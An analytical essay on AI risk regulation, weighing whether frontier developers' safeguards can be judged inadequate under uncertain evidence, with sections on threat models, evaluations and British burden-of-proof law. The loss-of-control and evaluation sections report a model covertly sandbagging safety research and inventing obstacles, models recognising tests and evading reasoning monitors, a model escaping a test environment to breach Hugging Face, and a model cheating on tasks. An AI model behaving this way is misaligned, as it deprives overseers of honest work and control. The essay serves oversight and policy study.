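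None of these trials tested the whole process of obtaining materials, making a dangerous pathogen and spreading it. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and its participants did the tasks as separate exercises. Even a large gain would have left open whether someone could complete the process, and no ethical trial could settle whether they could spread the pathogen.

### Loss of control

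To cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, a model would have to act against its developer's intentions, avoid detection or correction, gain enough access and resources to keep going, and then do enormous damage. There is now evidence for the early steps.

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which grew during training for reasons the company did not find.

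OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Many of the tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. But the model hid what it was doing, which is worrying. If a company relies on such a model to test the safeguards of the next one, poor work that looks like honest failure could leave faults in those safeguards.

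That is still very different from a catastrophe. The model stayed on OpenAI's computers, did less work than it could have, and did not stop OpenAI from studying it. To cause a catastrophe, a model would have to pursue some aim outside its assigned tasks, over a long period, while people tried to stop it.

An incident in July 2026 went further in one respect, because an escape led to a break-in outside any simulation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that its unreleased models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Booz Allen, a model found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live network. But OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability at the time, so the incident looks more like a task pursued far beyond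 its limits than an attempt to be free of human control. That difference could matter less than it seems to, since the affected company suffers the same breach either way.

Cohere left autonomous models off its list of dangers partly because it considered the threat models unclear. The breach makes that position harder to defend, but the evidence for the later steps still comes from theory and artificial tests, which some models can recognise as tests. The defences are also at an early stage. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks typically offer research directions for loss of control where they should specify safeguards.

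### Where the numbers come from

Analysts can put a number on a threat model by estimating each part and multiplying. SaferAI has done this for nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, which Barrett, Murray and colleagues describe in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They divide an attack into steps and ask how AI changes four quantities:

annual harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

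Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups each make 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The annual harm is $50 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attacks per group to 20 and the success rate to 10%, the harm rises sixfold, to $300 million.

Errors multiply too. If each of those three increases could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true change could be anything from a fall of a quarter to a 48-fold rise. Barrett and colleagues use a computer simulation that repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its plausible range. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

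Records of past attacks can help with the figures for a world without AI, but the effect of AI is estimated by judgement. Barrett and colleagues showed human experts, and language models acting as experts, how AI systems scored on two hacking benchmarks. The experts then estimated how a system with a given score would change each quantity. This step is the weakest part of the method, because nobody has measured how a benchmark score translates into successful crimes, and language models may simply repeat opinions from their training data. The method is still valuable because two people who disagree about the total can find out which quantity they disagree about. For cybercrime, they can also check some of their estimates against what happens next.

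For disasters without any precedent, the difficulty begins earlier, with listing what could go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem. An analyst who counts only past events will give every new kind of disaster a probability of zero. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. Total losses up to time *t* are then

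*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of events by that time and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the average annual loss is the expected number of events a year times the average loss per event.

The US government already asks insurers to do part of this. For its terrorism insurance programme, it has had them estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. An insurer can answer by looking up whom and what it insures in that part of the city. But the exercise has it assume that the bomb goes off, and it couldn't work out from its records how often to expect such an attack. Carpenter and colleagues also need underwriters to estimate how often a catastrophe will happen, which for AI would be a guess, perhaps a careful one.

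Carpenter and colleagues hope that detailed scenarios will curb both exaggerated fears and complacency, because an underwriter can spot an implausible link in a full story. But detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people rated a Californian earthquake that caused a deadly flood as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America, although the second includes the first. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters apart, but this does not fully protect against the error, since the underwriters still read the story.

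Neither method validates a threat model, because each assumes that the steps are possible and that each can lead to the next, then estimates how often the full sequence occurs.

### From "unvalidated" to "no finding"

Premise 3 supports the objection only if a threat model must be validated before it can support a finding. That requirement is absurd if validation means that the harm has already occurred. Older industries learned from their accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that an irreversible or global disaster would leave no chance to do so. The requirement would also shield the most dangerous activities most from criticism, because the more irreversible the disaster, the longer people would have to wait before criticising the precautions against it.

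It would be just as absurd to let any imaginable disaster support a finding, since someone can tell a frightening story about almost anything. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) suggests how to tell which unknown dangers deserve serious attention. His most basic test is whether acting involves more uncertainty than not acting. Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to a nuclear war, but so might not building it, and nobody has reason to think either more likely. Introducing a new species of earthworm, by contrast, clearly involves more uncertainty than not introducing it.

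Hansson argues that lopsidedness is necessary but not enough. He also asks whether the activity is new. For example, particles from space with at least as much energy as those in powerful accelerators have always hit the Earth. Considering this ended some physicists' worry that accelerators might create a form of matter that would swallow the planet. His remaining tests are whether the effects would be limited in space and time, and whether the activity disturbs a complex system, such as the climate, that people might be unable to restore.

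Biological weapons and loss of control do well on these tests. An epidemic or a model beyond human control could spread without any natural limit, and there is no evidence comparable to the cosmic particles that humanity has already survived machines more capable than itself. Cyberattacks are usually easier to contain, and their damage is easier to repair, but the evidence for them is so much better that Hansson's tests are hardly necessary.

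Whether the danger is lopsided depends on the decision. AI helps defenders find and fix software flaws, and it may help scientists make vaccines, so it is debatable whether developing a more capable model raises the total risk. The danger is much more lopsided when the decision is whether to release the same model without its safeguards, because it is hard to see how refusing to help with a pathogen could make an epidemic more likely, except by hindering some legitimate research.

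These tests partly specify what counts as good reason to believe in the hazard, which a finding of unproven adequacy requires. They do not measure how likely a disaster is, so a finding of excessive risk still lacks the probability estimate it needs. Regulators who act under uncertainty often apply a similar standard by asking for a plausible causal hypothesis.

A finding that measures are missing can rest on evidence about only part of the chain of steps leading to harm. If every step is necessary, blocking one prevents the harm, so a reviewer mainly needs to know that the safeguard blocks its step. There is good evidence that models help novices plan biological work, so a developer has reason to restrict that help even though nobody has shown that the later steps would succeed. The reviewer still needs a rough idea of how feasible the later steps are, because the safeguard prevents very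 little if they are nearly impossible.

Developers are also responsible for some of the missing validation. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company that has never written down how its model could contribute to an attack has little basis for objecting that its critics' account of such an attack is incomplete.

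## What immature evaluations can and cannot show

Premise 4 says that evaluations of AI models are immature. At least one frontier developer agrees. When it announced the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the science of model evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". The premise is true, but it could count against either side, because immature evaluations are also a poor basis for saying that safeguards work.

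### What each kind of result supports

Testers can evaluate a model's capabilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. They might test capabilities by asking the model to break into a simulated network, and behaviour by giving it a chance to lie, cheat or sabotage its work. They test safeguards by having people or programs attack the model's defences.

| Evaluation | What a worrying result supports | What a reassuring result supports |
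|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do this task | The model lacks the ability, or the testers failed to bring it out |
| Behaviour | The model sometimes misbehaves in this situation | The model behaves well here, perhaps because it recognised a test |
| Safeguard strength | An attacker can beat this defence at this cost | These attackers could not beat it in the time they had |

A model that fails to break into a network may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. As of December 2025, only seven of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dealt with it.

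Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers overlook this problem. They reviewed five companies' policies as of early 2025. They argue that tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, but that several of the policies treat the result as the model's actual ability. They also say that none of the five properly allows for false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that the tests miss.

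Testers can easily miss an ability because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a frontier system's abilities depend on its context, prompts and connected tools, and on the other software it works with. A model that fails a task in a plain chat window might succeed once a customer connects it to specialised software.

### Tests that models outgrow

The nonprofit METR measures models by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

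METR needed new tasks because models could already complete nearly all of the old ones. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a regulator had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have told whether the model exceeded it.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. METR's estimates depend on how long people take to do each task, which is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

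It is also hard to measure how much better one model is than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks every measure of AI ability has this problem because, unlike a thermometer, none has units of constant size.

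Work that requires judgement is even harder to test, because no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This kind of judgement matters for one of the main dangers developers watch for, AI that speeds up AI research.

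METR tried to measure that danger directly in October 2026 by examining how much AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Even with unusual access, METR remained unsure because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

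### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide what it can do. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two similar limitations: the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and they may have stronger hidden abilities.

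Testers have some defences against deliberate underperformance. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI system check the model's reasoning for signs of it and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved. The approach relies on the model's reasoning being readable and the developer's answers being true. A model that evades such monitors undermines the first condition, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's covertly poor work on safety research.

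When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this mainly undermines reassuring results, but it can also distort worrying ones. A model that thinks a scenario is fictional might behave harmfully because that seems to fit the story.

### Attacks on safeguards

Britain's AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the best-defended ones took its experts much longer. The FAR.AI researchers could not reliably bypass the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are compatible because the models, attackers and budgets were different.

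Together they suggest that some safeguards have improved. Collman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that defences against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of a model's release, and that there was no principled reason to expect this to change. The best-defended models now seem to take longer to jailbreak, but their defences can still be broken.

A safeguard's surviving an attack is limited evidence that it works, because the next attacker may be better. Anthropic used to rely heavily on bug bounties, which reward outsiders who find jailbreaks. It then set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which it had compared with bounties on its biological weapons filters. A filter that had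 withstood the bounty participants could still have had weaknesses that this system would find.

The number of attempts tested also limits what an evaluation can show. If 1,000 randomly chosen attempts all fail, a statistician can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 3,000 successes. Real attackers learn from their failures and share what works, so the danger could be greater than this calculation implies.

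### Acting before the tests could settle the question

In May 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, stricter safeguards aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. It had not confirmed that the model had reached the threshold for these protections, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, the company could keep the lower level of protection only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Uncertainty was therefore enough to trigger the safeguards, without confirmation that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic had introduced this approach in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because they might miss new dangers or be too cautious. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer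 below the threshold, reasoning that evaluation science was too immature for it to know how large the buffer should be.

OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology, meaning that it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give such help, and added the safeguards as a precaution.

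These decisions make it hard for either company to argue that nobody should act until the tests are conclusive, but they don't show that a critic may condemn a company's safeguards on the same evidence. Adding a filter is a fairly inexpensive precaution, and Anthropic says it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost.

In November 2026 Anthropic went further and acted on a forecast. Its policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI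 models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, partly because its tests had not produced the clear evidence it hoped for. The original plan was that a model would reach a clear danger threshold, Anthropic would add safeguards, and the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, models approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

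Biology was Anthropic's main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them is not enough for a strong argument that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

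The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still the current version in December 2026, sets the two side by side:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
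| AI with access to sensitive systems that might sabotage them | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that AI won't carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a catastrophe |
| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and publish externally reviewed risk reports | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers, nor malicious insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

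Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for the first two dangers but does not guarantee it. For the third, it says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI, because if one company stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. For the same reason, it weakened its earlier pledge to pause.

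The argument that stopping alone would make things worse may be a good reason for Anthropic to carry on, but it is not evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The policy partly reflects this. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead by pointing to the risk from its rivals, it must explain the comparison. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must both approve the risk report.

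Version 3 also does not specify what makes an argument "strong". Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment, and says that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, calls for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded inside AI companies. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

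### The asymmetry argument

A claim that safeguards suffice covers every plausible attacker, every dangerous ability and every situation the model might meet, and testers can only sample these. Showing that a safeguard fails may take only one good counterexample, so a tester who finds just one of ten weaknesses may still have enough evidence. If the tester misses all ten, the results will give the developer false comfort.

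According to the asymmetry argument, immature tests undermine the claim that safeguards are adequate at least as much as the claim that they are inadequate. A developer cannot dismiss its critics because the tests are unreliable and then cite the same tests as proof of safety.

The argument best supports a finding that safeguards have not been proven adequate. Anthropic's description of its biology tests fits that finding almost exactly but does not support a finding of excessive risk, because the company cannot argue strongly that the risk is low or that it is high.

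### The objection from false alarms

Poor tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, as the Active Site trial suggested for tests of biological knowledge. METR caught GPT-5 cheating on many tasks, and a tester who misses the cheating may credit a model with an ability it lacks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar complaint about forecasts based on time horizons. He compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their models do inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap may arise partly because test tasks are tidier than real ones, but anyone relying on the tests needs to know about that difference.

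How much false alarms matter depends on the test. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. Let *s* be the chance that her test detects the ability if it is there, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability is *s*/(*s* + *f*) if it passes the test and (1 − *s*)/((1 − *s*) + (1 − *f*)) if it fails. The table uses invented figures for three tests:

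| Test | *s* | *f* | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding and realistic | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Unreliable in both directions | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Easy screening test | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |

A pass on the demanding test nearly settles the question, while a fail leaves a lot of doubt, which is the asymmetry in the argument. This asymmetry almost disappears with the unreliable test and reverses with the easy one, where a fail is much more informative than a pass. For example, a model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses probably cannot guide someone through making one.

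Easy tests used to provide good reassurance when models failed them, so the asymmetry does not hold for every test. But frontier models now pass those tests, which is why Anthropic lost its strong argument for low risk in biology. Developers now have to rely on harder tests, which are better at finding danger than at ruling it out.

False alarms are less of a problem when testers attack safeguards. If a tester gets the model to give a forbidden answer, and an expert confirms that the answer is correct and useful, the safeguard has failed. A test that would give the same result whether or not the danger is real supports neither the critic's claim that safeguards are inadequate nor the developer's claim that they are adequate.

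### The objection that evaluators choose what to look for

An evaluator who expects to find danger can keep testing until something alarming turns up. If she runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that mentions only the test that raised the alarm would be very misleading.

Even a careful evaluator's choices affect the result. METR (2026) found that updating its task set changed the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks were better, but said it had chosen them without rigid criteria.

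This objection mostly doesn't apply to a working attack on a safeguard. If a tester tries a hundred methods and only the last one works, it still works, and a real attacker is also free to keep trying. The objection is much stronger against claims about how often something happens. If a tester tries a hundred scenarios and only the last one provokes sabotage, the result shows that the model is capable of sabotage but is little evidence of how it usually behaves, so a reviewer needs to know about the other ninety-nine attempts.

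Developers make such choices too, and can have reasons to prefer a reassuring result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. The new policy reduces that incentive by requiring less when a model crosses a threshold.

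Anthropic also changed its definition of the automated research threshold in April and July 2026, only months before deciding that it had met the threshold. Since the July change, the threshold has excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Anthropic's explanation, that it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, is reasonable, but the company was still choosing the test it would have to pass.

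Evaluators on both sides could reduce the problem by stating their tests in advance and publishing all the results, including failed attacks. Where a developer can censor the results, METR's agreement with Anthropic offers a partial solution. It allowed METR to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, so readers would at least know which conclusions they could not check.

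## Who must prove what in the regulation of major hazards

When tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. The burden of proof determines who must prove a point, and the standard of proof determines how strongly they must prove it. Immature tests favour the developer if critics have to prove that its safeguards are inadequate, but count against it if it has to prove that they are adequate. British safety law places much of the burden on the company that creates the danger, which is the basis of an important reply to the objection from uncertainty.

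### Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act

In an English criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove every element of the offence. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes an exception. Section 3 requires every employer to run its business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose the public to risks to their health or safety. Under section 40, an employer accused of breaking this duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. It only has to show that this is more likely than not.

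Within a year of the Act's passing, an MP asked the government to move the burden of proof back to the prosecution. The employment minister, Harold Walker, refused (Hansard, 18 February 1975). He said defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable, because the duty itself requires them to. The courts have since held section 40 compatible with the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, as the High Court noted in *Pullen, R (on the application of) v Health & Safety Executive*.

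Walker's reasoning fits frontier developers well. A developer knows which safeguards it considered, what they would have cost and why it rejected them, while outsiders mostly have to guess. The Future of Life Institute, for example, could not find out how much the companies spend to protect their model weights.

### What the prosecution must prove first

Even under section 40, the prosecution must first prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that the employer exposed somebody to a risk. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered what the prosecution must show to do this. A man working on a farm had died when his dumper truck overturned and buried him in its load. According to *R v Chargot*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS, there were no witnesses and nobody established the precise cause. A jury still convicted all three defendants, including a director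 who had to pay a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs.

The Lords rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution should have had to identify what they did wrong. The Act requires employers to achieve a result, and the man's death was enough to suggest that these employers had not achieved it. They then had to prove that they could not reasonably have done more.

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so critics of frontier developers cannot rely on an accident to show that safeguards are inadequate. In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), the Court of Appeal quoted Lord Hope on prosecutions of employers where the danger has not yet hurt anyone. The prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer failed in its duty, and merely asserting that a danger existed is unlikely to be enough. A critic who followed this rule would have to name a danger and a failure, rather than just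 complain that a developer hasn't proved its model safe. She could cite, for example, FAR.AI's finding that an attacker could reliably get past Grok 4.5's safeguards for less than $300.

The prosecution of London's Science Museum succeeded even though there were no known victims. Hansard for 8 November 1989 records that the authorities charged the museum after an inspection of its water cooling plant. Two cooling towers contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a kind of pneumonia caught by breathing in contaminated droplets. The museum argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public.

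The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). It held that "risks" in section 3 means "the possibility of danger", and that exposing people to that possibility is enough to break the law. The judges thought the museum's narrower reading would make a law meant to prevent harm much harder to enforce. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) concludes from the ruling that employers must properly address anything that presents a possibility of danger. However, HSE expects them to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm.

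The ruling helps critics with Premise 3, because the prosecution did not have to trace the bacteria from the towers to a visitor's lungs. But the prosecution could rely on ample existing proof that cooling towers can endanger people. In 1985, an outbreak linked to a cooling tower at a hospital in Stafford had killed 28 people. There is similar proof for AI-assisted break-ins, but not for AI-assisted epidemics or a catastrophic loss of control.

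In *EGS*, the Court of Appeal considered whether the prosecution must also prove that a company should have seen the danger. In 2006 a nine-year-old boy leant through the gap beside electric gates and pressed the exit button on the back of the pillar. The gates opened and crushed him. The trial judge stopped the main charge against the firm that installed the electrical parts, partly because he thought the risk was not foreseeable. A major supplier's managing director had testified that putting the button there was common practice, and no standard forbade it.

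The Court of Appeal allowed the case to continue. It held that the prosecution had to prove only that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful, even if a reasonable firm would not have noticed it. What the firm could have foreseen may matter later, when it tries to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defeat the first stage of a case just by pointing out that AI has no settled standards.

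The Act does not cover fanciful risks. When a pupil died after falling on a playground step, the Court of Appeal overturned the headmaster's conviction because there was no evidence that the school had exposed the child to a real risk. Lord Hope took this to show that the law "does not aim to create an environment that is entirely risk free". A jury that heard the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks could hardly call that risk fanciful, but jurors might well disagree about whether the risk of human extinction is.

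### What a company could have known

A company that has to prove it did enough still has a good defence if nobody knew at the time that more was needed. Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire from 1971 to 2001. For 18 of those years she probably worked in noise of about 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, and it slightly damaged her hearing. An official code of practice from 1972 recommended a limit of 90 decibels. She sued for negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

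The Court of Appeal found for her. It held that the Factories Act required a workplace to be safe in fact, whatever risks people thought acceptable at the time. The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). The majority held that courts must judge what is "safe" by the general knowledge and standards of the time. An employer with average knowledge could rely on the official code until the late 1980s. The majority also allowed such employers time to introduce protection, so they were not liable before 1990.

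The two dissenting judges thought employers should have known about the danger by 1976 and could have provided ear protection at no great cost. They would have held the employers liable from 1978. The judges' disagreement was partly about how far a company may rely on official guidance when the research behind it suggests that some people will still be harmed.

The Courtaulds group and Pretty Polly could not have relied on the code for as long as the average employer, because they had understood by the beginning of 1983 that noise below 90 decibels would damage some workers' hearing. They were potentially liable from 1985 rather than 1990. The UK Supreme Court accepted a test from a 1968 case, under which an employer with "greater than average knowledge of the risks" may have to take more than the standard precautions.

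This protects AI developers against hindsight, because a court that followed *Baker* would not judge the safeguards of 2024 by what testers learned in 2026. But it also weakens the defence that a company did as much as its competitors. Frontier developers know more about their models than anyone else does, and some have written that their tests could not rule out serious help with biological weapons. The developers know only that they cannot exclude a harm, though, whereas Pretty Polly knew that the noise would harm some of its workers.

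### The duty to demonstrate

Section 40 applies in court, usually after an accident or a bad inspection. Operators of the most dangerous sites must make their case to a regulator much earlier. The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. It is named after an Italian town contaminated with dioxin by a chemical plant accident in 1976. Article 5 requires operators to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and to be able to prove to the authorities at any time that they have done so.

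Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, known as COMAH, impose the same two duties. HSE's guide for major-hazard inspectors leaves operators to decide how to demonstrate that their measures are sufficient, while inspectors assess the argument and can check on site that the operator is complying. For a new site in the more dangerous of COMAH's two tiers, the process goes roughly like this:

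1. The operator sends the authorities a safety report before construction, and updates it before the site starts up. The report identifies possible major accidents and explains the measures against them.
2. The authorities examine the report. The operator may not go ahead until it has their conclusions.
3. If inspectors see a further measure that looks reasonable, they discuss it with the operator, who must either adopt it or show that its cost would be grossly disproportionate.
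4. If neither the inspectors nor the operator can identify another such measure, the operator has done enough.
5. If the measures are seriously deficient, the authorities must prohibit the operator from running the site, or the affected part of it. If the operator merely fails to send the required information on time, they may do so.

A poor safety report does not automatically close a chemical works. The operator has to make the case that the works is safe, but the authorities are required to shut the works down only if they find a serious deficiency.

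The rules for offshore oil and nuclear power are stricter. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore installations to write a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator accepts its safety case. Nuclear site licences also require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and an operator may need the regulator's consent to restart a reactor after a planned shutdown.

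Under the nuclear rules, a reactor at Hunterston B, a Scottish power station, stayed shut for more than two years. EDF shut it down in March 2018 to inspect its graphite core and found more cracks than the existing safety case allowed. To restart it, EDF had to write a new case showing that it could still shut the reactor down safely, even in an earthquake. ONR, the regulator, did not have to prove that the cracks would cause an accident. It accepted the new case in August 2020, but only for about six more months of operation.

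### The night before the *Challenger* launch

NASA's contractors normally had to show that the space shuttle was ready to fly. On 27 January 1986, the evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended a delay. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber and let hot gas escape. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight, and the forecast was much colder than that.

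NASA managers challenged the Thiokol engineers' recommendation not to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers' evidence was weak, because they had found damage to the seals after a warm flight as well as a cold one. Thiokol's managers held a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. All seven astronauts died. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". He described this as a complete reversal of the usual position.

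The commission later examined all the earlier flights, including those that had come back with undamaged seals. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. These figures were ample evidence that nobody had shown the seals to be safe at 36°F (2°C), the temperature at launch, even though they could not have proved that *Challenger* would explode.

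In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that the managers were largely following NASA's normal rules, which required engineers to support their claims with numbers. If she is right, the burden of proof can reverse without anyone intending it. Managers who were used to challenging claims of safety challenged a claim of danger in the same way, and the launch went ahead because that claim did not meet their standard.

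The same thing could happen at a frontier developer with a release date to meet. If employees who doubt a model's safety have to prove that it is dangerous, they will usually fail because the tests are immature. Anthropic's earlier policy reversed that burden by letting the company keep weaker protections only if a model was clearly far from the danger threshold.

### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write a safety case before major decisions such as releasing a model. An independent reviewer would examine it, and the company's board or a regulator would use it to decide. The reviewer would assume that the model is unsafe unless the developer convincingly argues that it is safe. The developer would also have to state the conditions under which its argument holds, such as who can use the model and with what safeguards.

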